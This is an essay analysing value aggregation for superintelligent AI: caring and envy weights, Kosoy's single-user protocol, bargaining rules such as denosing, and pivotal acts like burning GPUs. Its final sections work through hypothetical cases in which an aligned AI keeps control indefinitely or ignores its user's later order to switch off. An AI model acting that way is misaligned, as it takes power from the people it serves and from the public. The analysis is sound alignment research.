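The economist Robin Hanson objects, in his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, that giving Harriet any extra weight could lead Robbie to steal for her. He also thinks Russell pictures a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, he argues, the robots would watch for violations and work together to discourage them, and cheating would be no worse a problem than it is with clever human servants. That is a good answer for household robots, but it doesn't help with a superintelligence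 that serves one user, because then only Harriet has the robot and other people have to rely on how much she cares about them.

### Caring, envy and pride

Russell represents this concern as a number. Let *a* be Alice's own well-being and *b* be Bob's. Alice's utility is *a* + *Cb*, where *C* is her *caring factor* for Bob. If *C* is positive, she will give up something to help him. If it is zero, she is completely selfish, and if it is negative, his suffering pleases her, which Russell calls "negative altruism". Well-being here means things like shelter, warmth and safety. The farmer's wish not to live under Dana's rule counts only if her rule makes him worse off in that sense.

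Envy and pride complicate the formula. Alice's envy, *E*, makes her unhappy to the extent that Bob is ahead of her, and her pride, *P*, makes her happy to the extent that she is ahead of him:

*U* = *a* + *Cb* − *E*(*b* − *a*) + *P*(*a* − *b*) = (1 + *E* + *P*)*a* + (*C* − *E* − *P*)*b*

The net weight on Bob is therefore *C* − *E* − *P*. If Alice's caring factor is 0.3 and her envy and pride are 0.2 each, the net weight is −0.1. She cares about Bob, but an AI that served her would still gain by making him worse off.

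Russell thinks negative altruism is far more common than one might expect, and that it comes more from envy and pride than from sadism. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

Some economists suspect that generous people give for the "warm glow" they feel from giving. If Dana values only the glow, *b* doesn't appear in her utility function, and the AI could satisfy her with a convincing film of healthy villagers. The reply works only if she cares about the villagers themselves.

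### Kosoy's model of partiality

Dana has to care about billions of people, most of whom she will never meet. Kosoy has sketched a toy model of how a person who favors some people over others might value them all. She designed it to avoid the paradoxes of population ethics, which she blames on trying to be impartial.

The model gives every interaction between two people a positive number that depends on its type. Adding these up, with older interactions counting for less, gives one person's affinity to another. The higher the affinity, the shorter the link between them, and the *social distance* from Alice to a stranger is the length of the shortest chain of links that connects them. Alice's reward at a given time is

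Σ λ^(distance to *p*) × (welfare of *p*)

summed over every person *p*, and her utility adds up these rewards over time, with later ones discounted. The number λ lies between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of distance multiplies a person's weight by λ. The number of people within reach grows with distance too, by some factor *G* per unit. Kosoy requires λ to be less than 1/*G*, so that the weights shrink faster than the crowd grows. The total then stays finite even if there are infinitely many people.

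Suppose Dana has 100 people at distance 1, 10,000 at distance 2, a million at distance 3 and 100 million at distance 4, with everyone else at distance 5. Let λ be 0.005. (These numbers are invented.) A stranger at distance 5 then counts about three trillionths as much as Dana does, but the 7.9 billion strangers at that distance together have 1.3% of the total weight.

The model cannot represent enemies, because every interaction in it brings people closer. A neighbour Dana quarrels with every day would therefore count for more than a stranger. The AI could also raise its score by introducing Dana to people who are already doing well, which would increase their weight without helping anybody. Kosoy says the formula is only qualitatively right, so these may be faults in the formula rather than in the idea behind it.

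### Dividing a very large pie

A tiny weight can still be worth a great deal if there is enough to share. Suppose the AI divides resources *R* between Dana, who gets *x*, and *N* other people, who get *y* in total and share it equally. It maximises

(1 − *w*) ln *x* + *w* ln *y*

where *w* is the weight Dana gives to everyone else together. The logarithm, ln, means that each doubling is worth the same, however much someone already has. In the example that *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

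An extra unit of resources adds (1 − *w*)/*x* to Dana's utility if she gets it, and *w*/*y* if the others do. The AI maximizes her utility by making these equal, which happens at *y* = *wR*, so the others get a fraction *w* of the resources.

Let *w* be 0.01, and let *R* be ten billion times today's world output. Dana takes 99% of this and the others share the remaining 1%, so each of them gets about 100 million times today's average share. For the farmer, that is more than a trillion dollars a year, more than most countries produce. The strangers in the network example had slightly more than 1% of the weight, so they would do about as well. Even if *w* were one in ten billion, the others would keep today's average share.

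Most of this generosity comes from growth. If *R* were only today's output, a *w* of 0.01 would leave everyone else with a hundredth of the present average, and many would starve. So the reply is much weaker before the AI has produced its enormous wealth. Growth also can't supply more of some things, such as a particular marsh that Dana and the farmer both want.

### When the others get nothing

The logarithm matters even more than growth does. Suppose instead that Dana's utility is linear, (1 − *w*)*x* + *wy*, so that the billionth unit is worth as much to her as the first. With *w* at 0.01, a unit is always worth 0.99 if Dana gets it and 0.01 if the others do, so the AI gives her everything. It would do the same if *w* were 0.49. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a similar formula, *x* + *my*, for people who value a shared good *m* times as much as their own projects. If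 *m* is less than 1, someone who holds all the power spends nothing on the shared good. But a group of *N* such people can gain by agreeing to fund it if *N* is at least 1/*m*.

We can describe a range of cases between the logarithm and the straight line by letting the value of an extra unit to someone who already has *c* units fall as 1/*c*^γ. Setting γ to 1 gives the logarithm, and setting it to 0 gives the straight line. Suppose *R* stays the same, Dana has a weight of 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 is divided equally among eight billion people.

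| γ | What each of the others gets, compared with today's average share |
|---|---|
| 2 | Almost 10 billion times as much |
| 1 | 100 million times as much |
| 0.75 | About 11,000 times as much |
| 0.5 | About one eight-thousandth |
| 0 | Nothing |

At γ = 2, the AI gives nearly everything away, because Dana soon has almost all she can use. If γ is below about 0.6, the others end up poorer than people are today. Many economists estimate that γ is around 1 or higher for household incomes, which favours the reply. But nobody has measured how people value an income billions of times larger than any household has ever had.

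A user can have an unlimited want that isn't selfish. Suppose Dana wants as many herons as possible, each worth as much to her as the last, but her concern for people grows only logarithmically with what they get. Her utility is *h* + *k* ln *y*, where *h* is what the AI spends on herons, *y* is what it spends on people, and *k* is how much she cares about people. The AI spends on people until she would value another unit equally if it went to herons, which happens at *y* = *k*. People therefore get a fixed amount however rich the world becomes, and the rest goes to herons.

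A desire for rank can leave others with nothing even when returns diminish. If well-being in Russell's formula is the logarithm of what people have, others get the fraction (*C* − *E* − *P*)/(1 + *C*) of the total. With a caring factor of 0.3 and no envy or pride, that is 23%. If envy and pride add up to 0.2, the share falls to 8%, and if they add up to 0.3, it falls to zero. If they add up to more than 0.3, the AI can always raise Dana's utility by making everyone else poorer, and no amount of growth helps them.

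Kind people can have some of this taste too. When asked about her own utopia, Kosoy guessed, with low confidence, that it would be a world where happy endings outnumber unhappy ones and nobody suffers eternal torture or true death. She also put herself among the top in things that not everyone can have, such as high status and a leading role in events, though she was leaving aside any bargaining with other people. How much this taste matters depends on how strong it is compared with her concern for others.

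Spite has the same effect as excessive pride, though it can be aimed at fewer people. Dana might care about nearly everyone but hate her former husband, or one ethnic group. The average weight she gives to other people would then be positive, but the AI would still harm the people she hates.

### Can designers remove the spite?

Russell cautiously suggests that designers make the AI ignore negative altruism. He takes the idea from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell proposes to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. He is more hesitant about pride and envy in his book, because they may be essential to self-esteem and are hard to tell apart from caring only weakly about others.

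The formula shows why they are hard to tell apart. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.32 and envy and pride totaling 0.2, while Beth has a caring factor of 0.1 and no envy or pride. Each gives other people exactly a tenth of the weight she gives herself, so they make the same choices. If a designer could delete Alice's envy and pride, her weight on others would more than triple, while Beth's would not change. An AI that infers values only from choices, as Kosoy's protocol does, cannot tell which of them it is serving.

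Sadism is easier to detect, since a negative net weight affects choices. But setting that weight to zero would only make a sadistic Harriet indifferent, and her robot would still walk past someone having a heart attack. To protect other people, the designers would have to choose a positive weight themselves. The AI would then no longer serve only its user's values, and the designers would decide how much everyone else matters.

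### What the reply needs

The reply therefore holds only if two things are true of the user. First, she gives other people, including those she likes least, a positive weight even after subtracting her envy and pride. Second, the value she gets from further spending on her own consumption, or on any cause she cares about, falls fast enough that the AI eventually serves her values better by spending on other people.

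Experiments on giving and power offer evidence about how much weight people give to others' welfare. On diminishing returns, Forethought finds it somewhat plausible that most people today are "easygoers", who might want a Milky Way full of flourishing humans and care little about the galaxies beyond it. It warns that this could change if people reflect on their values, if they run out of wants that can be satisfied, or if technology lets one person benefit from enormous resources. The problem remains under Kosoy's protocol, even though it ignores any new values Dana forms after launch. Once the AI has satisfied nearly all the wants she had at launch, it will use the remaining resources for any that have no limit, even if they were a tiny part of what she cared about.

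A promise could protect people whom the user doesn't care about. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, Kosoy promises that a superintelligence aligned to her would fairly compensate any human or AI that had helped bring about an outcome she favours, if the superintelligence didn't already represent them in proportion. She also thinks that anyone who builds an aligned AI alone should commit to not making people "predictably regret" supporting the project or failing to oppose it. Someone left destitute would surely regret not opposing it, so this commitment could protect a stranger even if Dana's wants had no limit. But under Kosoy's protocol, the AI would infer Dana's values and keep her promise only as far as those values favoured keeping it.

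## The reply that the user can be a group

Defenders can also replace the single user with a group. If the AI serves the whole town, the farmer doesn't have to hope that Dana cares about him, because the AI pursues his utility function along with everyone else's. Kosoy considers alignment to many users an important problem, though she would solve the case of one user first. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a practical reason to work on groups now. If two nations can't agree on what a jointly owned AI should do, they may race to build their own.

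An AI that serves a group still needs a single objective. Somebody has to choose a rule for combining the members' utility functions into one, and the same member can do well under one rule and terribly under another.

### Adding up utility functions

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. For two people, the AI maximises

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their utility functions, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each of them counts. A larger group adds more terms.

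In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that a group with reasonable preferences must use such a sum. He assumed that the members and the group all value gambles at their expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two outcomes whenever all its members are. The second assumption means that the group's utility depends only on its members' utilities. By the first, a coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of the two, both to each member and to the group. So when every member's utility is halfway between its values for two outcomes, the group's must be too. Only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant that affects no choices, always does this. If the group also welcomes every *Pareto improvement*, a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody, the weights must all be positive.

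Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights, and they are hard to choose because utility functions have no common unit. Suppose Dana rates treating the mosquitoes at 10, draining the marsh at 4 and doing nothing at 0, while the farmer rates them at 6, 10 and 0. With equal weights, treating wins by 16 to 14. But a utility function only records which outcomes and gambles a person prefers, so ratings of 18, 30 and 0 would describe the farmer's preferences equally well. With those ratings, draining would win by 34 to 28.

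Narens and Skyrms discuss the same difficulty with Adam and Eve, who have to decide which of them does the washing. Even if they know each other's preferences perfectly, there is no fact about how their units of preference compare, so they can't tell whether Eve's gain from not washing outweighs Adam's loss. People still make such comparisons. Harsanyi's explanation was that we imagine being Eve, with Eve's tastes, and ask whether we would rather be her washing or Adam washing. But the answer depends on who is imagining, so Dana and the farmer could each do this honestly and arrive at different weights.

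Maximizing a weighted sum can also lead to very unequal shares. Suppose two people have a dollar to divide, and each cent is worth as much to them as the last. With equal weights, every division has the same total, including the one where one person takes everything. If the weights differ even slightly, the person with the higher weight gets the whole dollar.

### When members disagree about the facts

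Harsanyi's theorem also requires the members to agree on how likely things are. If they don't, maximizing a sum of their utilities with fixed weights can leave every member worse off by their own estimates. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved this with an example involving a cake.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to halve the cake, which is worth 20 to each. They could also tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to halving it.

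No robot with fixed weights would make that bet. If Alice's share of the weight is between a third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. Outside that range, it favours the same person every time. At the exact boundaries, it is indifferent between two options but still can't give both people 27.

The general rule follows from a short argument. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for one member without being worse for another, where each member judges by their own beliefs. Before the AI has seen anything, such a policy maximises *w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂], where E₁ is the expected value according to the first member's beliefs and E₂ is the same for the second. Each expected value is a sum over everything the AI might observe. The AI can therefore plan for each observation *o* separately, and once it has seen *o* it maximises

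*w*₁P₁(*o*) E₁[*U*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂P₂(*o*) E₂[*U*₂ | *o*]

P₁(*o*) is the probability that the first member gave in advance to the observation *o*, taking the AI's actions as given. Each member's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become nine to one in Alice's favour, and she gets the whole cake. If the members share beliefs, these probabilities are equal, so their relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

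The effect builds up over time. Suppose Dana and the farmer start with equal weights and disagree about one yes-or-no question each year. Each time, Dana gives a 60% chance to what happens and the farmer gives it 40%. Her weight relative to his grows by half each year, so after ten years she has about 98% of the total. She would also have about 98% of the resources under the logarithmic utilities that made a tiny weight so valuable with a sole user. If the farmer had been completely certain of something false, his weight would have dropped to zero as soon as the AI observed that it was false.

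An AI that starts out serving a group could therefore end up serving mostly one person. Every member would have agreed to the arrangement, because each expected to be the one who was right. The members could insist on fixed weights instead, but then they would have to turn down bets that all of them want to make.

Critch makes the strong assumption that the members know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Dana would normally learn something from the farmer's disagreement, especially if he has seen things she hasn't, and Critch suggests that she might even give up some weight in exchange for his information. The result also does not determine the starting weights. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob completely is Pareto optimal, but Bob would never agree to it if he could do better on his own.

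### Bargaining from a fallback

Bargaining theory deals with Bob's problem by starting from the *disagreement point*, the outcome everyone gets if there is no deal. A bargaining rule then picks an outcome that is at least as good for everyone as no deal. The rule also has to handle the lack of a common unit for comparing people's utilities. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* explains that people could manipulate a plain sum by rescaling the utility functions they declare. For this reason, John Nash in 1950, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky in 1975, looked for rules that rescaling can't affect.

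Nash's rule picks the outcome with the largest product of gains:

(*U*₁ − *d*₁) × (*U*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what the two people get at the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is doing nothing about the marsh, treating the mosquitoes scores 10 × 6 = 60 and draining the marsh scores 4 × 10 = 40. Tripling the farmer's numbers triples both products, so treating still scores higher.

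The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule first finds the most that each person could gain from any acceptable deal. It then gives everyone the same fraction of that maximum, and makes the fraction as large as possible. (If no available outcome gives equal fractions, a natural substitute is the outcome whose smallest fraction is largest.)

Suppose Dana and the farmer have two acres to divide and get nothing without a deal. Dana can use only one acre, for a clinic, while the farmer could use both. If utility is the number of usable acres, Nash's rule gives them an acre each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Dana two thirds of an acre and the farmer one and a third, so that each gets two thirds of the most they could have used. The farmer gets more under this second rule because he could have used more land, which is not obviously fair to Dana.

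Both rules also favour people who are less afraid of losing the deal. Suppose Dana and the farmer divide a single field. The farmer values his share in proportion to its size. A share *x* is worth √*x* to Dana, so a quarter of the field is worth half as much to her as all of it. She has more to lose by holding out for a large share, since a small one is already worth so much to her. Nash's rule gives her a third of the field, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives her about 38%.

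Kindness can be a disadvantage too. Suppose Dana values her own share *x* in proportion to its size, and adds the farmer's share multiplied by Russell's caring factor *C*. The farmer cares only about himself. Under Nash's rule her share is

*x* = (1 − 2*C*) / (2 − 2*C*)

or nothing at all once *C* reaches one half. At *C* = 0 they divide the field equally. At *C* = 0.3 she gets about 29%, though she would have preferred an equal division. The rule treats the farmer's land as partly a gain for her, and so lets him have more of it. The sort of person whom defenders would trust as a sole user would therefore tend to do badly in a bargain with selfish people.

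### Kosoy's bargain

In 2021 Kosoy proposed that an AI with many users should choose the outcome by cooperative bargaining among them, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. She considers this fallback natural because she expects an unaligned AI to kill everyone if nobody builds an aligned one.

If the fallback is everyone's death, the strong and the weak start bargaining from the same position, an advantage that Kosoy's short description doesn't cover in detail. If the disagreement point were instead whatever each person could take or destroy by force, someone able to burn the farmer's crops could count the unburnt crops as part of what the farmer gains from a deal, and claim most of the remaining benefits for himself.

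It guarantees only that no user gets an outcome worse than death. Kosoy thinks a reasonable rule would guarantee more. As a lower bound, she suggests imagining that the AI builds a *private utopia* for every person, as isolated from the others as that person wants. Each utopia could contain any number of new people whom the AI creates, and groups who agree on what they want could share one. Nobody could simulate another existing person without that person's consent.

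Bargaining should be able to improve on private utopias. If Alice's utopia and Bob's each contain something the other finds very unpleasant but the owner doesn't much care about, a good bargaining rule removes both. Kosoy also thinks people care little about what happens far away from them, whatever they say, so private utopias would already be close to the best outcome from each person's point of view.

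She wants five things from a solution. It should be acceptable to her, to the vast majority of people (at least if they think it through and argue honestly), and to the key stakeholders. It should also waste as few Pareto improvements as possible and be obvious enough that people settle on it without much negotiation. By "acceptable" she means much better than paperclips, and not worth starting an AI race or a war to improve on. In the racing model, meeting that standard would lower the enmity between teams.

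Wei Dai doubted that private utopias would suit people who spend much of their lives competing for status, which is hard to do alone. Kosoy replied that a person's utopia could include low-status people, created by AI, for that person to dominate. She admitted that this could be bad but said she would still prefer it to an AI turning the world into paperclips.

Dai also pointed out that a utilitarian, who cares about the total amount of good in the universe, might be almost as disappointed by private utopias as by paperclips. He roughly guessed that private utopias are halfway between paperclips and a perfect world on a logarithmic scale. If paperclips were worth 1 and a perfect world 10²⁰, halfway would be 10¹⁰, or one ten-billionth of what was possible. Kosoy answered that neither she nor most people are utilitarians, and that if most people were, the bargain would produce a world that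 suited them. This is a fair answer for a rule that is supposed to satisfy existing people, but it doesn't address the suspicion that most existing people are wrong, which was closer to Dai's worry.

The bargain also happens only once. A commenter imagined that 90% of users want to bring future people into later rounds of bargaining, while 10% agree only if their share of the power never shrinks. If the rounds kept repeating, the 10% might end up with nearly everything. Kosoy replied that the first bargain settles the outcome for good, at least in the mathematical ideal, and that the 10% would keep roughly 10% of the power forever. She accepts that in exchange for their support. So aligning the AI to a group wouldn't let anyone recall it later either.

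### The person everyone hates

Kosoy noticed that Nash's rule could lead to bad outcomes for notorious people, whom millions of others would like to see suffer. In a small invented example of this, the AI must choose between two outcomes and may not toss a coin to decide.

| | Everyone else | The hated person |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome A: the AI leaves the hated person in peace | 0.9 each | 0.9 |
| Outcome B: the AI makes the hated person miserable | 1 each | 0.1 |
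| No deal: everyone dies | 0 each | 0 |

With *n* users, the product for A is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times, while the product for B is always 0.1. With 21 users, A scores about 0.109 and wins. With 22 it scores about 0.098, and Nash's rule chooses B. (Coin tosses would change the numbers but not the pattern.)

In a large enough group, the others hardly need to enjoy the cruelty for it to outweigh the hated person's loss. Moving him from 0.9 to 0.1 divides the product by nine, but eight billion other users can make up for that with a gain of less than three ten-billionths each. His only firm protection is that the product falls to zero if he does no better than he would by dying.

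A rule that maximises the payoff of the worst-off user chooses A however many users there are, because 0.9 is more than 0.1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also chooses A, where everyone gets at least 90% of their best possible payoff, whereas in B the hated person gets 0.1 out of a possible 0.9, or about 11%. Kosoy therefore preferred this rule and thought that it should secure her lower bound, unless some users' best possible payoffs were enormously larger than others'. She also expected to have to filter out a few users with extreme values and knew that people might lie about what they want.

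### Taking the nosiness out

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can still let one person control another's life. Say Dana has fallen in love with a woman, and the very devout farmer can't bear the thought of the couple living together, even if he never sees them. The numbers below are again invented, and death is worth 0 to both Dana and the farmer.

| Dana's life | Value to Dana | Value to the farmer | Product |
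|---|---|---|---|
| With her partner | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Alone | 3 | 10 | 30 |

Nash's rule makes Dana live alone. So does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because the smallest fraction is 30% if she is alone and 20% if she is with her partner. The farmer gets his way just because he minds so much. Kosoy raises the same kind of case when she asks what would happen if most people were disgusted by gay sex and wanted it to stop everywhere. Kosoy would rather put up with things she disapproves of happening far away than let other people control her life.

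Her remedy is an operation that she calls *denosing*, since it takes the nosiness out of a utility function. She divides an outcome into each user's *experience history*, which is everything that user ever experiences, and a remainder *y*, which covers whatever people care about but nobody can observe directly. The denosed version of user *i*'s utility function *u* is

(*D*ᵢ*u*)(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*) = max over *x*′ of *u*(*x*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*)

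where *x*ᵢ is the user's own experience history, *x*₋ᵢ stands for the experience histories that the other users really have, and *x*′ runs through all those they could have had. The AI thus scores an outcome for the farmer as if everybody else's experiences were exactly as he would like. What Dana really experiences then makes no difference to his score.

The users bargain in two rounds:

1. They bargain with their denosed utility functions, and everyone's death is the disagreement point.
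2. The AI works out what the result is worth to each user according to their original utility function. These values become the new disagreement point, and the users bargain again with their original functions.

In the first round, the farmer's denosed utility is 10 whether or not Dana lives with her partner. Dana's is still 10 if she lives with her partner and 3 if she lives alone, because she doesn't care how the farmer lives. The products are now 100 if she is with her partner and 30 if she is alone, so she stays with her partner. By their original utility functions, this is worth 10 to her and 2 to the farmer. In the second round he can ask for her to live alone, but that would take her from 10 to 3, below her new disagreement point, so the rule doesn't allow it.

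The second round allows bargains that help both people. Suppose Dana also plays cards for money, which offends the farmer, and he drinks too much, which upsets her. Each would lose 1 by stopping and gain 2 if the other stopped. The first round changes neither habit, because neither person's denosed score depends on what the other is really doing. In the second round, they can both stop, which takes Dana from 10 to 11 and the farmer from 2 to 3.

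Denosing also protects the hated person. If the others gain from B only because they like the idea of his suffering, their denosed utility is 1 in both outcomes. The first round's choice then depends only on his utility, which is 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, so it chooses A for any number of users. The second round can't switch to B, because his utility would fall below 0.9. Kosoy concluded that there was much less need to filter people out, and a much better case that everyone would get at least a private utopia.

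The protection covers other people's experiences but not *y*. If the farmer believes that Dana's relationship offends God, and cares about the offence itself, his objection is about something nobody observes, so the operation doesn't remove it. Kosoy suggested a stronger version, which also ignores *y*, for users with extreme values.

A commenter pointed out a more awkward gap, which is that a user might want an experience that contains a detailed simulation of somebody else in pain. Denosing doesn't remove this wish, because it is about the user's own experience. If the AI grants it in the first round, the suffering becomes part of the disagreement point for the second, and the victim can't end it unless the other user agrees to stop. If the AI instead treats the simulated victim as a user with wishes of his own, the results can be just as odd. For example, someone who wanted to experience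 Hitler's suffering might experience Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

Kosoy agreed that a rigorous answer would need a theory of which programs the world is running, such as the one behind her one-user protocol. She hoped that a denosing operator within that theory could treat running another user's program, or checking whether it is running, as outside a person's legitimate concerns. Almost any experience would then satisfy the wish to watch that user suffer. The commenter asked whether people could get around this by describing their victim indirectly, for instance by asking for strong evidence that the sufferer was the real person. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic about finding an operator that works, but she hadn't constructed one, so for now denosing protects people less well from determined cruelty than from disapproval at a distance.

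### Bargaining among guesses about one user

Kosoy's protocol for one user has an optional bargaining step, which is among candidates for who that user is rather than among several users. *PreDCA* describes the earlier version of the protocol as selecting a subset of the AI's precursors that probably contains the user. The AI isn't trying to serve everyone in that subset. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the candidates come from different hypotheses about the world, and at most one of them is the real user. One hypothesis might contain Dana as she really is, another a Dana with slightly different values, and another a different person.

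In the optional step, the AI first chooses a policy in the ordinary way. It then infers what each possible user believes and wants, and applies Nash's rule to all of them, with the first policy as the disagreement point.

| | The bargain among users | The optional step in the one-user protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Real people | Possible versions of the one user, from different hypotheses |
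| What happens without a deal | Everyone dies | The AI follows the policy it had already chosen |
| What the bargain settles | How people share the future | How the AI acts while unsure who its user is |
| The farmer's position | He takes part | He takes part only if the AI thinks he might be the user |

Kosoy added the step to allow *acausal trade*, in which agents who can't communicate with or affect each other still cooperate, because each can work out what the other would do. A possible Dana in one hypothesis may care what happens if another hypothesis is true, and could accept slightly less in her own world in return for something she values in the other. These trades are between possible versions of Dana, so they don't give the townspeople a say.

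The two bargains are easy to confuse because their mathematics is similar. Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy for a group is also the best policy for a single agent who thinks that a weighted coin toss decided both how the world works and whose utility function counts. Kosoy's basic protocol has almost exactly this form, with the probabilities of the hypotheses as the weights. In Kosoy's protocol, evidence that Dana is the user raises her weight towards 100%, as it should, because the AI is finding out whom it serves. In a group, the same shift would mean that one member was taking over from the rest.

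### Cooperation that the AI arranges itself

Kosoy speculates that an AI with one user would itself arrange cooperation among everyone who could affect its creation or that of similar AIs. This cooperation would be *superrational*, meaning that each party cooperates because it expects others who reason the same way to reach the same decision. If she is right, designers may not have to write a rule for groups.

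She gives the idea only a sentence, but it might work roughly like this. Before anyone knows whose project will succeed, the head of a rival project, an official who could cut off Dana's electricity, and Dana herself might all prefer a pact under which the winner's AI looks after the others. No one has to sign it. If the rival and the official can predict that Dana's AI will treat them as the pact requires, they have less reason to race her or cut off her electricity. Dana gains from being predictable, so an AI that serves her may have a reason to honour the pact even after the other two can no longer stop it.

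The idea depends on other people being able to predict the AI well, and on the AI still caring about the pact after it has won. It would also reward people for being able to get in the way. The official with a hand on the switch would have a strong claim to a share, while the farmer, who may never have heard of the project, would have a very weak one. He would again have to rely on the concern of Dana, or of someone else who had a claim.

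## Acting first with one AI, or giving many people their own

Even if Dana made a pact with the head of the rival project, his AI could still kill everyone in the town she wanted hers to look after, if it were unaligned and he finished it a few months after hers. Whoever builds the first safe superintelligence therefore has to decide what to do about the next superintelligence, which may not be safe.

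Yudkowsky's answer is a *pivotal act*, a single action that removes the danger from other, unaligned AIs permanently or for a long time. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips companies use to train and run AI. The AI that did this would also have to stop factories from making more. People could then use the time to solve alignment properly.

### The case for one decisive act

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch quotes the core of Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose a careful laboratory builds an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) and leaves everyone else alone. Six months later, Facebook's AI researchers destroy the world with an unaligned one. If the laboratory stops only Facebook, an open-source group does it a year later. On this argument, the laboratory has to stop everyone from destroying the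 world with an unaligned AGI.

Yudkowsky says nobody has found the "pivotal weak act" that many people want because there isn't one. Such an act would use an AI too weak to be dangerous to prevent every other AI from ending the world, and it would have to be something people can't already do without that AI. The people running other projects don't want to stop, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. Stopping them takes an AI that can work out things its makers could not, and such an AI is dangerous if it is badly aligned.

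In most versions of the plan, people give the AI one bounded task and it stops when it has finished. This is attractive because less has to go right: the AI needs to know how to destroy some chips without hurting anyone, but not what a good future looks like. One sceptic replied that an AI able to do this safely would have to be so general that it might be almost as hard to build as one that fully shares human values.

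### Why PSI is not a tool for one task

Kosoy also wants an aligned AI to protect humanity from unaligned ones. Her preferred plan in *AI alignment metastrategy* (2023) begins with stopping as much other work on AI capabilities as possible. Researchers then develop the mathematical theory, test it in ways that would do little harm if it were wrong, and deploy an "AI defense system". Such a system can stop people from creating unaligned AI instead of disabling the AI afterwards. Kosoy doesn't say that PSI would be this system, or that it would burn anything.

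PSI would suit the job in one way, because it doesn't limit the AI's knowledge, its methods or the size of its impact. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* counts this as an advantage. The AI pursues goals in the world directly, and people don't have to understand its plans first. But this also means the AI has no built-in point at which its work is done.

The following consequence is a derivation from Kosoy's specification, which she does not draw herself:

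1. The AI chooses the policy with the highest expected utility for Dana. It has no separate goal of finishing a task.
2. The utility function it uses is the one Dana had before the AI began to influence her.
3. An order she gives after launch can tell the AI something about the world, or about what she valued before launch. It can't give the AI a new goal.
4. Nothing limits how much the AI may change, so only Dana's earlier values determine when it has done enough.
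5. The AI therefore carries out a limited act and hands power back only if those values rank this above everything else it could do.

Handing power back has to beat some attractive alternatives. Suppose the AI has removed the immediate danger, and Dana values a good future at 100 and a bad one at 0. She also gives some value to people governing themselves. If the AI keeps control, the future has a 99% chance of going well, but people don't govern themselves at all. If it hands everything back, the chance is 80%, and they govern themselves completely. It could also stay on as a guard that only prevents new unaligned AIs. In that case the chance is 95%, and Dana gets four fifths of the value she places on self-government. (The numbers are invented.)

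| Value Dana places on self-government | AI keeps control | AI stays as a guard | AI hands everything back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **99** | 95 | 80 |
| 30 | 99 | **119** | 110 |
| 100 | 99 | 175 | **180** |

With these numbers, the AI keeps control if Dana values self-government at less than 5, and leaves completely only if she values it at more than 75. If her value is between the two, the town gets a permanent guard that answers to nobody. Even if Dana sincerely said at launch that she wanted the AI to burn the chips and switch itself off, it would stay on if it concluded that this served her values better than her own plan did.

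An obedient AI has the opposite weakness. Dana can tell it to stop, but she has to be willing to, and people who receive emergency powers often find reasons to keep them. Under PSI, whether power returns to everyone else depends instead on how much she cared about that before she had any power, so the builders could in principle look for someone who cared about it a great deal.

They could also use a different design for the emergency. Kosoy expects her theory to help with other protocols, such as debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge. She is pessimistic about approaches based on corrigibility, but she thinks weak versions such as the Hippocratic principle may be feasible. But that principle wouldn't require an AI to leave once the danger has passed.

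### Solving the single-user problem first

Kosoy would start with one user, even though the first AI may never hand power back, which seems a good reason to work out how to serve everyone before building it. She generally starts with the simplest model and complicates it only when she understands it well and it is clearly inadequate. She also thinks the problem is urgent. She writes that the main way her plan could fail is that somebody else creates an unaligned AI before the defence system is ready. She also suspects that alignment will always make an AI somewhat less capable. If so, aligned AIs need a substantial lead, because they can't outcompete unaligned ones from an equal start.

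In a discussion of research priorities, Kosoy separated "atomic" alignment, which is the alignment of one AI with one user, from "social" alignment, which is the alignment of all AIs together with society. If atomic alignment falls behind AI's capabilities, the future contains almost nothing that people value. If atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment doesn't, a small part of the population gets absolute power and abuses it, and factions may fight wars. If both keep up, everyone benefits. She acknowledges that a design can reduce the danger from AI by giving a small group power over everyone else. She would arguably still prefer the second outcome to the first, though she can imagine versions of the second that are worse.

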